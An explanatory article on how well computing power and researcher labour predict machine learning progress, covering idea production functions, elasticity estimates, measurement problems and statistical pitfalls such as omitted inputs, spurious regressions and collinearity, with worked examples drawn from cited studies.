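# How well computing power and researcher labour predict progress in machine learning

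## What is being predicted, and how compute and labour are counted

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its results have improved quickly since about 2012, when deep learning (neural networks with many layers) overtook older methods at recognising images. Since then, the number of researchers has grown fast, and they have come to use far more compute, which means either the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the hardware that supplies it. Economists who study innovation treat compute and researchers as inputs and technical progress as the output, and try to estimate how much of the output is associated with each input. This is difficult partly for statistical reasons and partly because there is no agreed way to measure progress, compute or research labour.

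The question matters most to people who forecast AI under conditions unlike those of the past, such as slower growth in the supply of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR defines as the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute (the compute in a model's final training run) multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve only through experimental compute (trial runs and tests along the way). Both the horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Given these assumptions and trends, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. With OpenAI's projections of its own computing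 budget, their model puts the horizon at one month in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend.

That version leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues include them in an appendix, the loss of growth shrinks only from 50% to about 45%, even though the calculation gives researchers two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and experimental compute one third. The loss stays near half because training compute also raises the horizon directly, and because OpenAI's staff grew only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. Additional researchers could therefore be valuable even if researchers account for little of the recorded growth.

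Other forecasters consider the opposite case, in which research labour suddenly becomes plentiful because AI systems do the research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked what happens if many copies of software can fully replace researchers while the stock of chips stays the same. Progress could speed up enormously if clever planning can stand in for experiments, but not if every idea still needs a test that uses a lot of compute. Assumptions like these move forecast dates by years. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before then.

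### Measures of progress

The obvious output to measure is accuracy on a benchmark, a standard test that many teams take. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in computer vision, tests how well a program sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a field close to that limit can look stagnant when it is still improving. Going from 98% to 99% adds only one point but halves the errors. One can measure the proportional fall in errors instead, but then tiny changes near 100% look huge, since going from 99.0% to 99.5% also halves the errors.

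Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, have data on both compute and labour for the same computer vision papers. They measure progress by adding the logarithm of the proportional rise in accuracy to the logarithm of the proportional fall in error. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy scores log(0.6/0.5) + log(0.5/0.4), about 0.41. Going from 80% to 90% scores 0.81, exactly twice as much for the same ten points. The measure's weakness is its starting figure, which comes from the older models that the literature at the time used for comparison, so an undemanding baseline raises any new paper's score.

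Another measure of output is the compute that new methods save. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its basic training measure fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that researchers either pick one benchmark and one score and track the compute needed to reach it, or fit a statistical model that yields a single averaged figure. The estimate depends on the benchmark and on the size of the model, since some innovations save a lot of compute in large models and little in small ones. Cunningham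 and colleagues also collect estimates for the whole process of building a model, including one of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold.

The question also depends on whether progress is measured by accuracy or by compute saved. A team can raise accuracy by training a bigger model with old methods, so training compute directly affects accuracy. Compute saved excludes that effect, so the remaining question is whether using more compute for experiments leads to better methods.

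Papers and patents are easier to count. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study by Helmers and Overman, which found that after a synchrotron (a large X-ray source) was built in Britain, nearby scientists published more than scientists elsewhere in the country. Paper counts can therefore reflect the effect of equipment, but they give the same weight to a paper that changes a field and one that nobody reads. Patent counts can also mislead because, as Erdil and colleagues point out, a change in intellectual property law can alter the number of filings without any change in research. Confusingly, some studies use patents to measure research input rather than output.

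### Measures of compute

Besiroglu and colleagues use training compute, which is the easiest kind to obtain for single papers because readers can often calculate it from the published details of the model and hardware. This measure excludes the trial runs in which researchers choose their settings. If trial runs always used the same multiple of the final run's compute, excluding them would not affect the estimated effect of a given percentage increase in compute. But the multiple surely varies from paper to paper, which adds noise and tends to make compute look less effective than it was.

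Experimental compute is closer to what a research manager thinks of as a resource, but companies publish very little about it. Two estimates of the ratio of experimental to training compute at OpenAI in 2024 differ by a factor of 27. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that put research compute at one third of training compute. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since the 90% includes all training that did not feed into a released product. Still, Whitfill and Wu had to apply the one-third ratio to four companies in every year they studied, and they call it the coarsest of their variables.

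Compute can be counted in raw FLOP or in the number of near-full-size experiments it allows. A company with ten times the FLOP can run no more full-size experiments than before if its best models also take ten times as much compute to train. Whitfill and Wu tried both measures, and switching between them reversed their answer on whether research staff can substitute for compute.

The broadest measure is the stock of computing hardware in a country or the world. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the global stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. That figure includes chips used only to serve customers and never to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the level or share of companies' current spending on compute for AI systems that do research work.

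### Measures of research labour

Studies usually measure a company's labour by headcount. The figures that Whitfill and Wu bought do not separate researchers and engineers from sales or operations staff, so they track growth in research labour accurately only if the proportions stay the same as a company grows. For an academic field, one can count authors, but this counts a first-year student the same as the person who designed the method, and it may miss people whose projects failed.

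It is also unclear who counts as working in a field. In computer chess, an example from Erdil and colleagues, the relevant labour could be the people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group starts from almost nothing and grows much faster, so the choice can change the result considerably. Labour can also be estimated by dividing spending by wages, but this is less reliable when budgets are large, because the last person hired may be less productive than the average.

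Besiroglu and colleagues built a score for human capital, meaning research labour adjusted for skill, rather than rely on a count. They trained a neural network to compress the records of each paper's authors into one number that predicts how many citations the paper will get and how prestigious its journal or conference will be. The score has no natural unit, so nobody can say what it means for one team to have 10% more of it than another.

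### The idea production function

To connect the inputs to the output, Besiroglu and colleagues use an equation from the economics of growth, in a line of work that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

$$\text{new ideas} = B \times A^{\theta} \times S^{\gamma} \times C^{\beta}$$

Here *A* is the existing stock of knowledge, *S* is research labour, *C* is compute and *B* is a constant. "New ideas" means the amount by which *A* grows in a given period. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

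If γ is 0.3, then 1% more research labour produces about 0.3% more new ideas, and doubling the labour produces 23% more, since 2 to the power 0.3 is 1.23. The exponent β relates compute to new ideas in the same way.

The exponent θ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If θ is positive, past discoveries make new ones easier, and if it is negative, they make new ones harder because the easy ideas have already been found. When inputs stay constant, the stock of ideas grows by a smaller percentage each year if θ is below 1, but its growth accelerates if θ is above 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, θ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

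When knowledge grows at a steady rate and θ is below 1, the equation implies

$$g_A = \frac{\gamma\, g_S + \beta\, g_C}{1-\theta}$$

where each *g* is a growth rate. This is what a forecaster needs. Slower chip growth lowers $g_C$, and the damage depends on β and on θ. A wave of new researchers raises $g_S$ while it lasts, and the benefit depends on γ and on θ.

### Substitutes and complements

Multiplying the inputs together, as above, gives what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. METR (2026) describes it as the simplest model for a good that needs more than one input, and uses it to combine the coding and non-coding parts of research. The simplicity comes at a price, because the form fixes in advance how easily one input replaces another. A more general version leaves this open:

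$$\text{new ideas} = A^{\theta}\left[\gamma S^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \beta C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

In this version, γ and β are weights rather than exponents, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company trying to keep costs down raises its compute per researcher by σ%. The form is called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, because it assumes that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

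An invented example shows how much output depends on σ. Labour and compute have equal weights of one half, compute and existing knowledge stay fixed, and the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold. Output then rises 266-fold if σ is 2 and about 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and adding more researchers can never make it double, because the fixed amount of compute limits it.

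If the number of researchers grows by only 10%, output rises by between 4.8% and 4.9% in all three cases. We can therefore learn very little about σ from small changes in the mix, even though the effect of a very large change depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues regard Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate σ for AI research as inconclusive.

### Predictive power and marginal contribution

Researchers estimate the exponents by regression. They take logarithms, which turns the product of inputs into a sum, and then find the coefficients that bring the predicted outputs closest to the observed ones, usually by minimizing the sum of squared errors. R² is the share of the variation in the output that the fitted equation accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). For example, Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that compute explains 71% of the variance in ImageNet performance, which is an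 R² of 0.71.

Fixed effects are separate constants for separate groups. With a constant for each year, a regression compares papers from 2017 only with other papers from 2017. Besiroglu and colleagues use year effects to stand in for the stock of knowledge, arguing that everyone working in the same year can draw on the same published ideas. In their study of slowdowns, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own constant, and found that training compute accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation in the time horizon. This kind of R² does not measure differences between groups, because the constants have already absorbed them.

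Predictive power, in this sense, differs from marginal contribution, which is the extra progress that one more unit of an input would cause with the other inputs held fixed.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value in the data, relative to the lowest | 10,000 | 3 |
| Elasticity | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Resulting spread in output | about 4-fold | about 1.4-fold |
| Effect of 1% more | 0.15% | 0.3% |
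| Effect of doubling | 11% | 23% |

Input 1 accounts for about 18 times as much of the variance as Input 2, if the two are unrelated and have similarly shaped distributions on a logarithmic scale. Yet a 1% rise in Input 2 adds twice as much as a 1% rise in Input 1. The numbers are made up, but it is realistic for one input to vary much more than the other. Training compute in Besiroglu's papers spans more than four orders of magnitude, and no research team is 10,000 times the size of another.

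The skill score's lack of a unit also affects its elasticity. Squaring every team's score leaves the ranking of the teams and R² unchanged but halves the estimated elasticity, because a 1% rise in the old score is a rise of about 2% in the new one. A comparison between the elasticities of compute and skill therefore depends partly on how the score is scaled. The elasticities alone also can't show where to spend money, since 1% more compute and 1% more staff rarely cost the same.

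Even a well-measured elasticity gives an input's marginal contribution only if nothing else that matters changes along with the input. Strong teams may get more compute, and when inputs rise together (collinearity), it is hard for a regression to separate their effects. These problems can exist even when an equation fits the data closely. One of Whitfill and Wu's equations has an R² of 0.98 but yields an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. That estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the value itself is impossible in their model.

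## Long-run trends in researchers, computing stock and benchmark results

The simplest way to use an idea production function is to divide a field's rate of progress by the amount of research behind it and track the ratio over several decades. This requires no regression. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) does this for computer chips, crops, medicine and listed American companies, and calls the ratio research productivity. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, which would mean that a fixed number of researchers can keep improving a technology by the same percentage every year.

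Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of a highly skilled worker, rather than by counting people. This gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired, so spending on equipment counts too. The method also allows for a decline in talent as a field grows, since weaker recruits tend to earn less and so add less to the total.

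Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. The transistor count kept growing at about 35% a year despite the extra researchers, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The 2020 journal version of their paper reports the same figure. The fall is 8-fold on their most conservative measure of whose research counts and 26-fold on a broad one. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while research productivity fell 41-fold.

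When progress is steady, the fall in research productivity is simply the rise in effort turned upside down. We can't tell from it how fast a field runs out of ideas. For that, Bloom and colleagues compare the growth of effort with the growth of output. In the notation of the idea production function, with γ set to 1 and no separate term for compute, steady growth requires

$$1-\theta = \frac{g_S}{g_A}$$

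The estimates are about 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy, so 1% annual growth in research effort sustains about 5% annual growth in chip density but only 0.3% in general productivity. By this measure, new ideas are much easier to find in chips than in the economy as a whole. Research productivity still fell faster in chips, because chip companies expanded their research so quickly. A steep fall in research productivity in machine learning could also result from rapid growth in research effort, even if ideas are not unusually hard to find.

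Erdil and colleagues class the comparison of growth rates as a rough method, because the ratio of the two rates gives the true return to research only when effort and output both grow at steady exponential rates. Steady exponential growth poorly describes a field whose growth has recently accelerated.

Some economists object to the test itself. In an example from an OECD book, constant research effort raises a crop's yield by the same absolute amount every year. As the yield grows, the percentage gain falls from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, which Bloom and colleagues would count as falling research productivity. Others would say the researchers are as productive as ever. Benchmarks make the dispute worse because, as accuracy nears 100%, each equal gain in accuracy removes a larger percentage of the remaining errors.

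### Authors and benchmarks

Tamay Besiroglu, later the lead author of the paper-level study of computer vision, applied this approach to machine learning in his 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* It covers 93 benchmarks, most of them in computer vision and natural language processing (programs that handle text). According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, he estimated research effort by counting the unique authors who had papers on each subfield's topics in Web of Science, a database of academic papers, or on the preprint server arXiv.

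In computer vision, where he had 56 measures of progress, research effort grew about tenfold while the rate of improvement did not visibly rise. He found the same pattern in natural language processing and in machine learning on graphs (data about networks). He estimates that research productivity fell by 4% to 26% a year, depending on the subfield and the statistical model.

At the low end of that range, research productivity halves in 17 years, and at the high end it halves in a little over two. Differences in the author counts could explain much of this gap. If progress is steady and the number of authors rises tenfold, research productivity falls by 11% a year when the rise takes twenty years and by 21% a year when it takes ten.

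This measure of effort leaves out compute. If a team replaces ten graphics chips with a thousand and hires nobody, its measured effort stays the same, and whatever the new chips contribute makes its authors look more productive. Bloom and colleagues' measure would have included the purchase because it starts from spending. Erdil and colleagues, including Besiroglu, later gave this omission as an example of how a study can mismeasure its input, because a count of software researchers misses the growth in compute for experiments. In the paper-level study, Besiroglu and colleagues measured both researchers and compute.

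Omitting compute probably makes the fall in productivity look too small. Suppose that the number of authors rises tenfold, compute rises 10,000-fold and progress stays steady. If the elasticity of compute is 0.15, as in the previous section's invented example, the extra compute should have raised output fourfold. With γ equal to 1, productivity has fallen about 40-fold when compute is included, compared with tenfold when only authors are counted. These figures are only illustrative, but omitting compute understates the fall whenever compute helps and has grown.

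The dissertation also considers why each additional author might add less. Crowding among current researchers lowers output per person (γ below 1 in the idea production function), while past discoveries raise it (θ above 0). If γ is 0.5, doubling the number of authors produces 41% more new ideas, so research productivity drops by 29% at once even though no idea has become harder to find. The distinction between crowding and ideas getting harder to find matters for forecasts, because crowding gets no worse once a field stops growing, whereas easy ideas become scarcer for as long as people keep finding them.

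Machine learning has plenty of opportunity for crowding. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that even in specialised subfields, people inevitably work on the same problems and reach similar conclusions. The duplication does little harm when a method works, because someone publishes it, but others may never hear of a method that failed and so use compute trying it again. This argument is plausible but doesn't give a value for γ. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of innovation in general. One found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, and the other found that a larger stock of ideas makes further progress only slightly harder.

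Benchmark results are also an imperfect measure of progress. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) found that results on many benchmarks quickly approached their ceilings and that gains came in unforeseen bursts. Researchers working on a nearly solved benchmark can raise the score only slightly, however good their ideas are. A short record may also begin or end with a burst by chance, which could explain some of the spread in Besiroglu's estimates.

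A common complaint about such studies is that researchers also pursue aims that the chosen measure ignores. What's New Under the Sun responds with the example of corn, where research effort rose between 6-fold and 20-fold. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research that leads to higher yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%, which the newsletter finds hard to believe. The same calculation for computer vision gives a fall of 90%, which is easier to believe because vision researchers move from old benchmarks to new ones, whereas farmers still want more corn.

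### The computing stock, the workforce and the index

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include both compute and people, and their longest series cover about five decades. They use a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents that sum to 1:

$$\text{output} = B \times C^{0.20} \times S^{0.80}$$

*C* is the stock of computing hardware and *S* is the number of workers. The constant *B* sets the height of the curve and takes a different value for each measure of output. It is the only number that Douglas and Verstyuk fit to the AI data. The equation has no separate term for existing knowledge, which is *A* in the idea production function.

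The computing stock is estimated from American investment statistics. Each year's spending on computers and peripheral equipment is divided by the price of computing speed, in dollars per FLOP per second. The results are added up across years, minus depreciation. Almost all the growth in the stock comes from falling prices, since spending grew much more slowly. The stock includes every kind of business computer, from payroll machines to web servers, so using it to measure AI computing means assuming that AI research used a constant fraction of it.

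For labour, they use census data on people employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. This group is also far broader than AI research, and they again assume that AI researchers make up a constant share of it. They don't adjust directly for skill, noting that wages in these occupations have kept a steady premium over the general wage since 1970.

Douglas and Verstyuk use six series to measure output. Two count AI papers and AI patents per year, and three track the best results in image classification (ImageNet), language modelling (the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text) and computer chess. The sixth is their own Aggregate State of the Art in ML Index, which draws on Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results. The index covers 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, but only 1,106 of these have ten or more recorded results.

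The index works somewhat like a stock market index. For each day, Douglas and Verstyuk calculate how far new results exceed the previous best on each combination, then average these gains, giving more weight to combinations with more entries. They multiply the average by the number of combinations that improved that day and divide by the number introduced during the past year. Finally, they compound the daily figures and take the logarithm.

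This procedure lets the index continue after old benchmarks reach their ceilings, but it makes the index's growth rate hard to interpret. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 92% counts as a gain of 2.2%, but if the benchmark measures errors instead, the same result is a fall from 10% to 8% and counts as a gain of 20%. Dividing by newly introduced combinations also makes the index depend on how often people create benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk describe six versions of the index and give the fit only for the one they prefer.

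The number of combinations also matters for Besiroglu's result. The database held 50 in 2009 and 8,858 by late 2024, about 177 times as many. Bloom and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem for the economy. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, effort per product is flat, and research productivity may be constant for each product. They studied individual crops and companies to rule this out. Besiroglu counts authors across whole subfields but measures progress on single benchmarks, so the number of people working on a typical benchmark could have grown much less than tenfold. Many of the new combinations attract few researchers, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it.

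### Where the exponent of 0.20 comes from

Douglas and Verstyuk take the exponents from national accounts rather than estimating them from AI results. If markets are competitive, managers choose the best mix of inputs, and doubling every input doubles output, then each input's exponent equals its share of income. In a regression of results on inputs, an effect of progress can look like a cause, because managers may adjust staff and equipment when research is going well. Collinearity would also make such a regression unreliable.

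In 2017, pay made up about 80% of value added in the American scientific research and development services industry. Douglas and Verstyuk assign the remaining 20% to capital and treat all of that capital as computing. Capital's share in the economy as a whole was about 45%.

Nobody could have tuned 0.20 to match the curves, but the figure comes from an industry that includes biology and chemistry laboratories, and the non-wage 20% pays for buildings, instruments and profits as well as computers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that 0.20 could be an upper bound, because part of that share belongs to other inputs such as energy. It could just as easily be too low for deep learning, which uses far more computing than most research. In 2022 Besiroglu and colleagues had already estimated capital's share directly from deep learning papers.

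The assumption that doubling both inputs doubles output also rules out crowding, where researchers duplicate one another's work. Crowding should make the exponents sum to less than 1, but this cannot be detected from income shares.

### The 5:1 argument

Douglas and Verstyuk start from rough figures in which computing resources double about every two years, and AI papers and patents about every ten. An exponent of 0.20 connects these rates. Computing doubles five times in ten years, a 32-fold increase, and 32 to the power 0.20 is 2, so the output of papers and patents doubles once in the same period.

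The calculation works only if labour stays constant. The workforce in their data did grow, and faster than employment in general, although its growth slowed substantially after 2000. Labour has four times the exponent of compute, so even modest growth matters:

| Growth of the workforce | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 7.1 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 5.6 years |
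| Doubles every 8 years | 5 years |

In the last row, researchers contribute as much growth as computing does. The 5 to 1 ratio therefore describes only the compute term. With a growing workforce, the full equation predicts that papers and patents will double in less than a decade.

Douglas and Verstyuk do include the workforce when they draw their predicted curves, so its omission from the slogan does not affect the fits. As expected, the predicted curves climb too steeply. Papers and patents mostly lie above them in the early decades and usually below them in the last one. Douglas and Verstyuk offer another possible reason, compatible with the first, that capital's share may have been lower in earlier decades than in 2017.

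They conclude that Moore's Law is the dominant driver of progress and that labour is the most underappreciated input. These claims are compatible because the first concerns past growth and the second concerns marginal contribution. Computing grew far faster than the workforce, but 1% more workers raises output by 0.8%, while 1% more computing raises it by only 0.2%. Both claims depend on these exponents, which did not come from the AI data. If the true exponent for compute were 0.5, the marginal contributions would be equal.

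Douglas and Verstyuk support the exponent of 0.20 by comparing it with those in scaling laws, the power-law relations between the compute used to train a given kind of model and its performance. Most published scaling-law exponents lie between 0.05 and 0.15, which they consider remarkably close. The resemblance is weak evidence because a scaling law describes how performance on one task changes with compute when the method is fixed, while 0.20 is meant to describe a whole field in which researchers keep inventing methods. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the two exponents need not agree, and they mention work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with exponents as high as 0.6.

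### How closely the curves fit

| Output measure | R² | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.93 | 25 |
| Papers | 0.88 | 26 |
| Computer chess | 0.79 | 22 |
| Aggregate index | 0.73 | 14 |
| Language modelling | 0.71 | 9 |
| Image classification | 0.66 | 12 |

These values are respectable for an equation with one fitted number per series, but R² can be high for a steadily rising series even when the prediction misses much of the growth. If output rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale and the prediction rises half as fast, with its level adjusted to match on average, each error is half of the output's deviation from its mean. The squared errors then add up to a quarter of the total variation, and the usual formula gives an R² of 0.75. An R² of 0.73 for the aggregate index is therefore compatible with a model that misses about half of the index's growth.

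Each year's value in the table is similar to the previous year's, so the observations provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. Douglas and Verstyuk give this as a reason for using an equation with so few free parameters.

The equation also treats flows and levels of output alike. Papers per year are a flow, like the "new ideas" in the idea production function. A chess rating or an index of best results is a level, which accumulates the work of all previous years. The level and the flow grow together if everything grows at one steady rate for long enough, but they can diverge for many years when input growth speeds up. Douglas and Verstyuk recognise that if both inputs shrank while the record results stayed the same, the equation would oddly imply that research had become more productive.

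Falling research productivity is compatible with their result for papers. Suppose the number of papers doubles every ten years while benchmark results improve at a constant rate. The equation can predict the number of papers well even though each paper contributes half as much improvement as one did ten years earlier. Bloom and colleagues would call that a fall in research productivity, but an equation for the number of papers does not measure it.

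### Why benchmarks outpace the prediction

The worst misfit is in the speed of progress. Douglas and Verstyuk report that benchmark measures such as the aggregate index double in about 2.5 to 3 years, which multiplies output 16-fold to 28-fold from 2010 to 2022. If computing doubles every two years and output rises with computing to the power 0.20, output doubles only every ten years and grows 2.3-fold over the same period. Chess also grew considerably faster than this ten-year pace, and patents have grown about as fast as the benchmarks since 2012.

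Some of the gap may be an artefact of the units. An accuracy above 50% cannot double, so a doubling time for a mature vision benchmark makes sense only on another scale. Douglas and Verstyuk convert all the series to papers per year to compare them.

They first reply that the measures differ in kind. Image and language scores have ceilings, the index keeps adding new benchmarks, and chess ratings are relative to other players. They also suggest that better algorithms improve benchmark results more than they help people publish papers or obtain patents. This could explain why benchmark results grow faster, but the ceilings can't, because they slow the growth of scores.

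Their second reply is that AI's share of computing has probably risen. As a rough indicator, they compare the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of graphics chips, with American investment in computer equipment. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3% of that investment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The share has surely risen, but with their own exponent of 0.20, a sixfold rise in compute increases output by only 43%. Predicted growth between 2010 and 2022 therefore rises from a factor of 2.3 to 3.3, still far below 16.

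Douglas and Verstyuk also point to the training compute of landmark models, which doubled every five to six months after 2010, according to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* by the research organisation Epoch AI. If compute doubles every six months, an exponent of 0.20 implies that output doubles every 2.5 years, which is about the rate seen in the benchmarks. The equation would fit the index and most of the other measures better with this series, though not the papers.

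The agreement is impressive, but it holds only if AI's total research compute grew as fast as the compute used in its largest training runs. Compute that doubles every six months doubles 24 times in twelve years, while a national stock that doubles every two years doubles six times. AI's share of the stock would therefore have had to rise by a factor of 2 to the power 18, or about 260,000. Nvidia's relative revenue rose only sixfold. A more likely explanation is that the largest training runs took up a growing share of AI's computing, in which case their growth overstates the growth of total research compute. Douglas and Verstyuk also point out that AI's share of the national stock could not keep rising indefinitely, since it cannot exceed 100%.

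Their replies concern only computing, although the labour series has the same defect. If AI researchers became a larger part of the computing workforce, the series understates their growth. Because labour's exponent is four times computing's, a sixfold rise in AI's share of the workforce would raise predicted output 4.2-fold, compared with 1.4-fold for the same rise in its share of computing. The tenfold increase in vision authors reported by Besiroglu suggests that the correction could be large. A faster-growing research community could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but the aggregate data are not enough to separate labour's contribution from computing's.

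Douglas and Verstyuk also suggest in their conclusion that research productivity, *B*, may be growing exponentially. Allowing *B* to rise would close any gap, so these data could not refute the equation. A rising *B* would also conflict with Besiroglu's finding, unless the growth comes from inputs that his author counts leave out.

A harder test would be a comparison with a model in which research inputs have no effect and progress follows its own trend. Erdil and colleagues think a measure of research input should at least beat this model before anyone uses it for prediction. They report that often none of the available measures improves the fit significantly. Douglas and Verstyuk show that their equation does much better than a forecast in which output doubles every two years along with computing, but they do not compare it with a plain exponential trend.

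## Why inputs that grow together are hard to separate

A plain exponential trend is hard to beat as a predictor because nearly everything in machine learning grows over time, including papers, chips, staff and benchmark results. A regression of one rising series on another usually fits well, whether or not one causes the other. The difficulties are easiest to see in an invented field whose true elasticities we know.

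In this field, compute grows 4-fold a year and research labour 1.3-fold. Output, *Y*, depends on nothing else, and the elasticities are 0.15 for compute and 0.30 for labour:

$$\log Y = a + 0.15 \log C + 0.30 \log S$$

In natural logarithms, compute grows by 1.386 a year and labour by 0.262. Output therefore grows by 0.15 × 1.386 + 0.30 × 0.262 = 0.287, or 33% a year. Over ten years, compute rises about a million-fold, labour 14-fold and output 18-fold. Compute accounts for 73% of the growth in output, although a 1% increase in labour raises output twice as much as a 1% increase in compute.

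An analyst who has figures for compute but not for labour will find an elasticity of 0.287/1.386, or 0.21. One who has only headcounts will find 0.287/0.262, or 1.09. Both equations fit almost perfectly and forecast well while the inputs keep growing at their old rates, but their forecasts can go wrong when those rates change. If compute stopped growing and labour did not, output would grow by 8% a year. The first analyst would predict no growth, and the second would predict 33%.

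### Omitted inputs

Both errors follow from a standard formula. When a regression includes compute but omits labour, its coefficient on compute is

$$b_C = \beta_C + \beta_S\,\delta$$

where the two βs are the true elasticities and δ is the slope from regressing log labour on log compute. In the example δ is 0.262/1.386, or 0.189, because labour rises by about 0.19% whenever compute rises by 1%. The coefficient is therefore 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.189 = 0.21. For the regression on labour alone, the slope runs the other way and equals 1.386/0.262, or 5.28, which gives 0.30 + 0.15 × 5.28 = 1.09.

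Omitting labour makes compute look about 40% more effective than it is, while omitting compute makes labour look more than three and a half times as effective as it is. Because compute has grown much faster than staff in most AI data, elasticities estimated from headcounts or author counts alone deserve more suspicion than those estimated from compute alone.

Some omitted inputs come from outside the field under study. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, cite residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network. Language models commonly use them, but the idea owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the people responsible. Including all of computer vision would overcorrect, because most vision papers have nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill also suspect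 that measuring only company research makes the estimated return too low, because academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than the companies' did. Total research input would then have grown more slowly than company input, and the same progress would imply a higher return.

### Regressions between unrelated trends

Compute and labour both affect output in the example, but a series with no effect on output would fit just as well. If house prices in some city rose by a steady 10% a year, a regression of the field's output on those prices would give an elasticity of 3.0 and an R² close to 1.

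Unrelated series can appear related even when they have no steady trends. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, used random walks, which move up or down by a random step each period and so tend to drift for long stretches. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 periods long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test at the 5% level should produce 5 false positives in 100 cases, but it produced 76. With five unrelated series as explanatory variables, it produced 96, and the average R², adjusted for the number of variables, was 0.59.

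The test fails because it treats the errors in successive periods as independent. In a random walk, a value far above average usually has neighbours that are also far above average, so 50 observations contain much less information than the test assumes. Granger and Newbold calculated that in their simplest case the *t*-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) should exceed about 11, instead of the usual 2, for a result to count as significant. Giles (2015) notes in *Illustrating Spurious Regressions* that a larger sample makes the problem worse.

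Granger and Newbold recommended also regressing the change in one series on the change in the other. In their simulations with random walks, this brought the false-positive rate close to the correct 5%. They cited a regression of British consumption on the money supply and a category of spending for 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the year-to-year changes.

Douglas and Verstyuk partly avoid this problem by fixing their exponents in advance, but any series that grew at a similar rate to their inputs would fit about as well.

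### Collinearity

The obvious repair for an omitted input is to include it. With perfectly steady growth, that does not help. Log labour is then an exact multiple of log compute plus a constant, and every pair of elasticities that satisfies $1.386\,b_C + 0.262\,b_S = 0.287$ fits the data equally well. These pairs imply very different futures:

| Elasticity of compute | Elasticity of labour | Past growth of output | Growth if compute stays flat | Growth if labour stays flat |
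|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 33% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 33% | 16% | 15% |
| 0 | 1.09 | 33% | 33% | 0% |

Real inputs depart somewhat from their trends, which makes an estimate possible but often useless. When two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each estimated elasticity is larger than it would be with uncorrelated inputs by a factor of

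$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

A correlation of 0.99 gives 1/0.0199, or about 50. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows about 7-fold.

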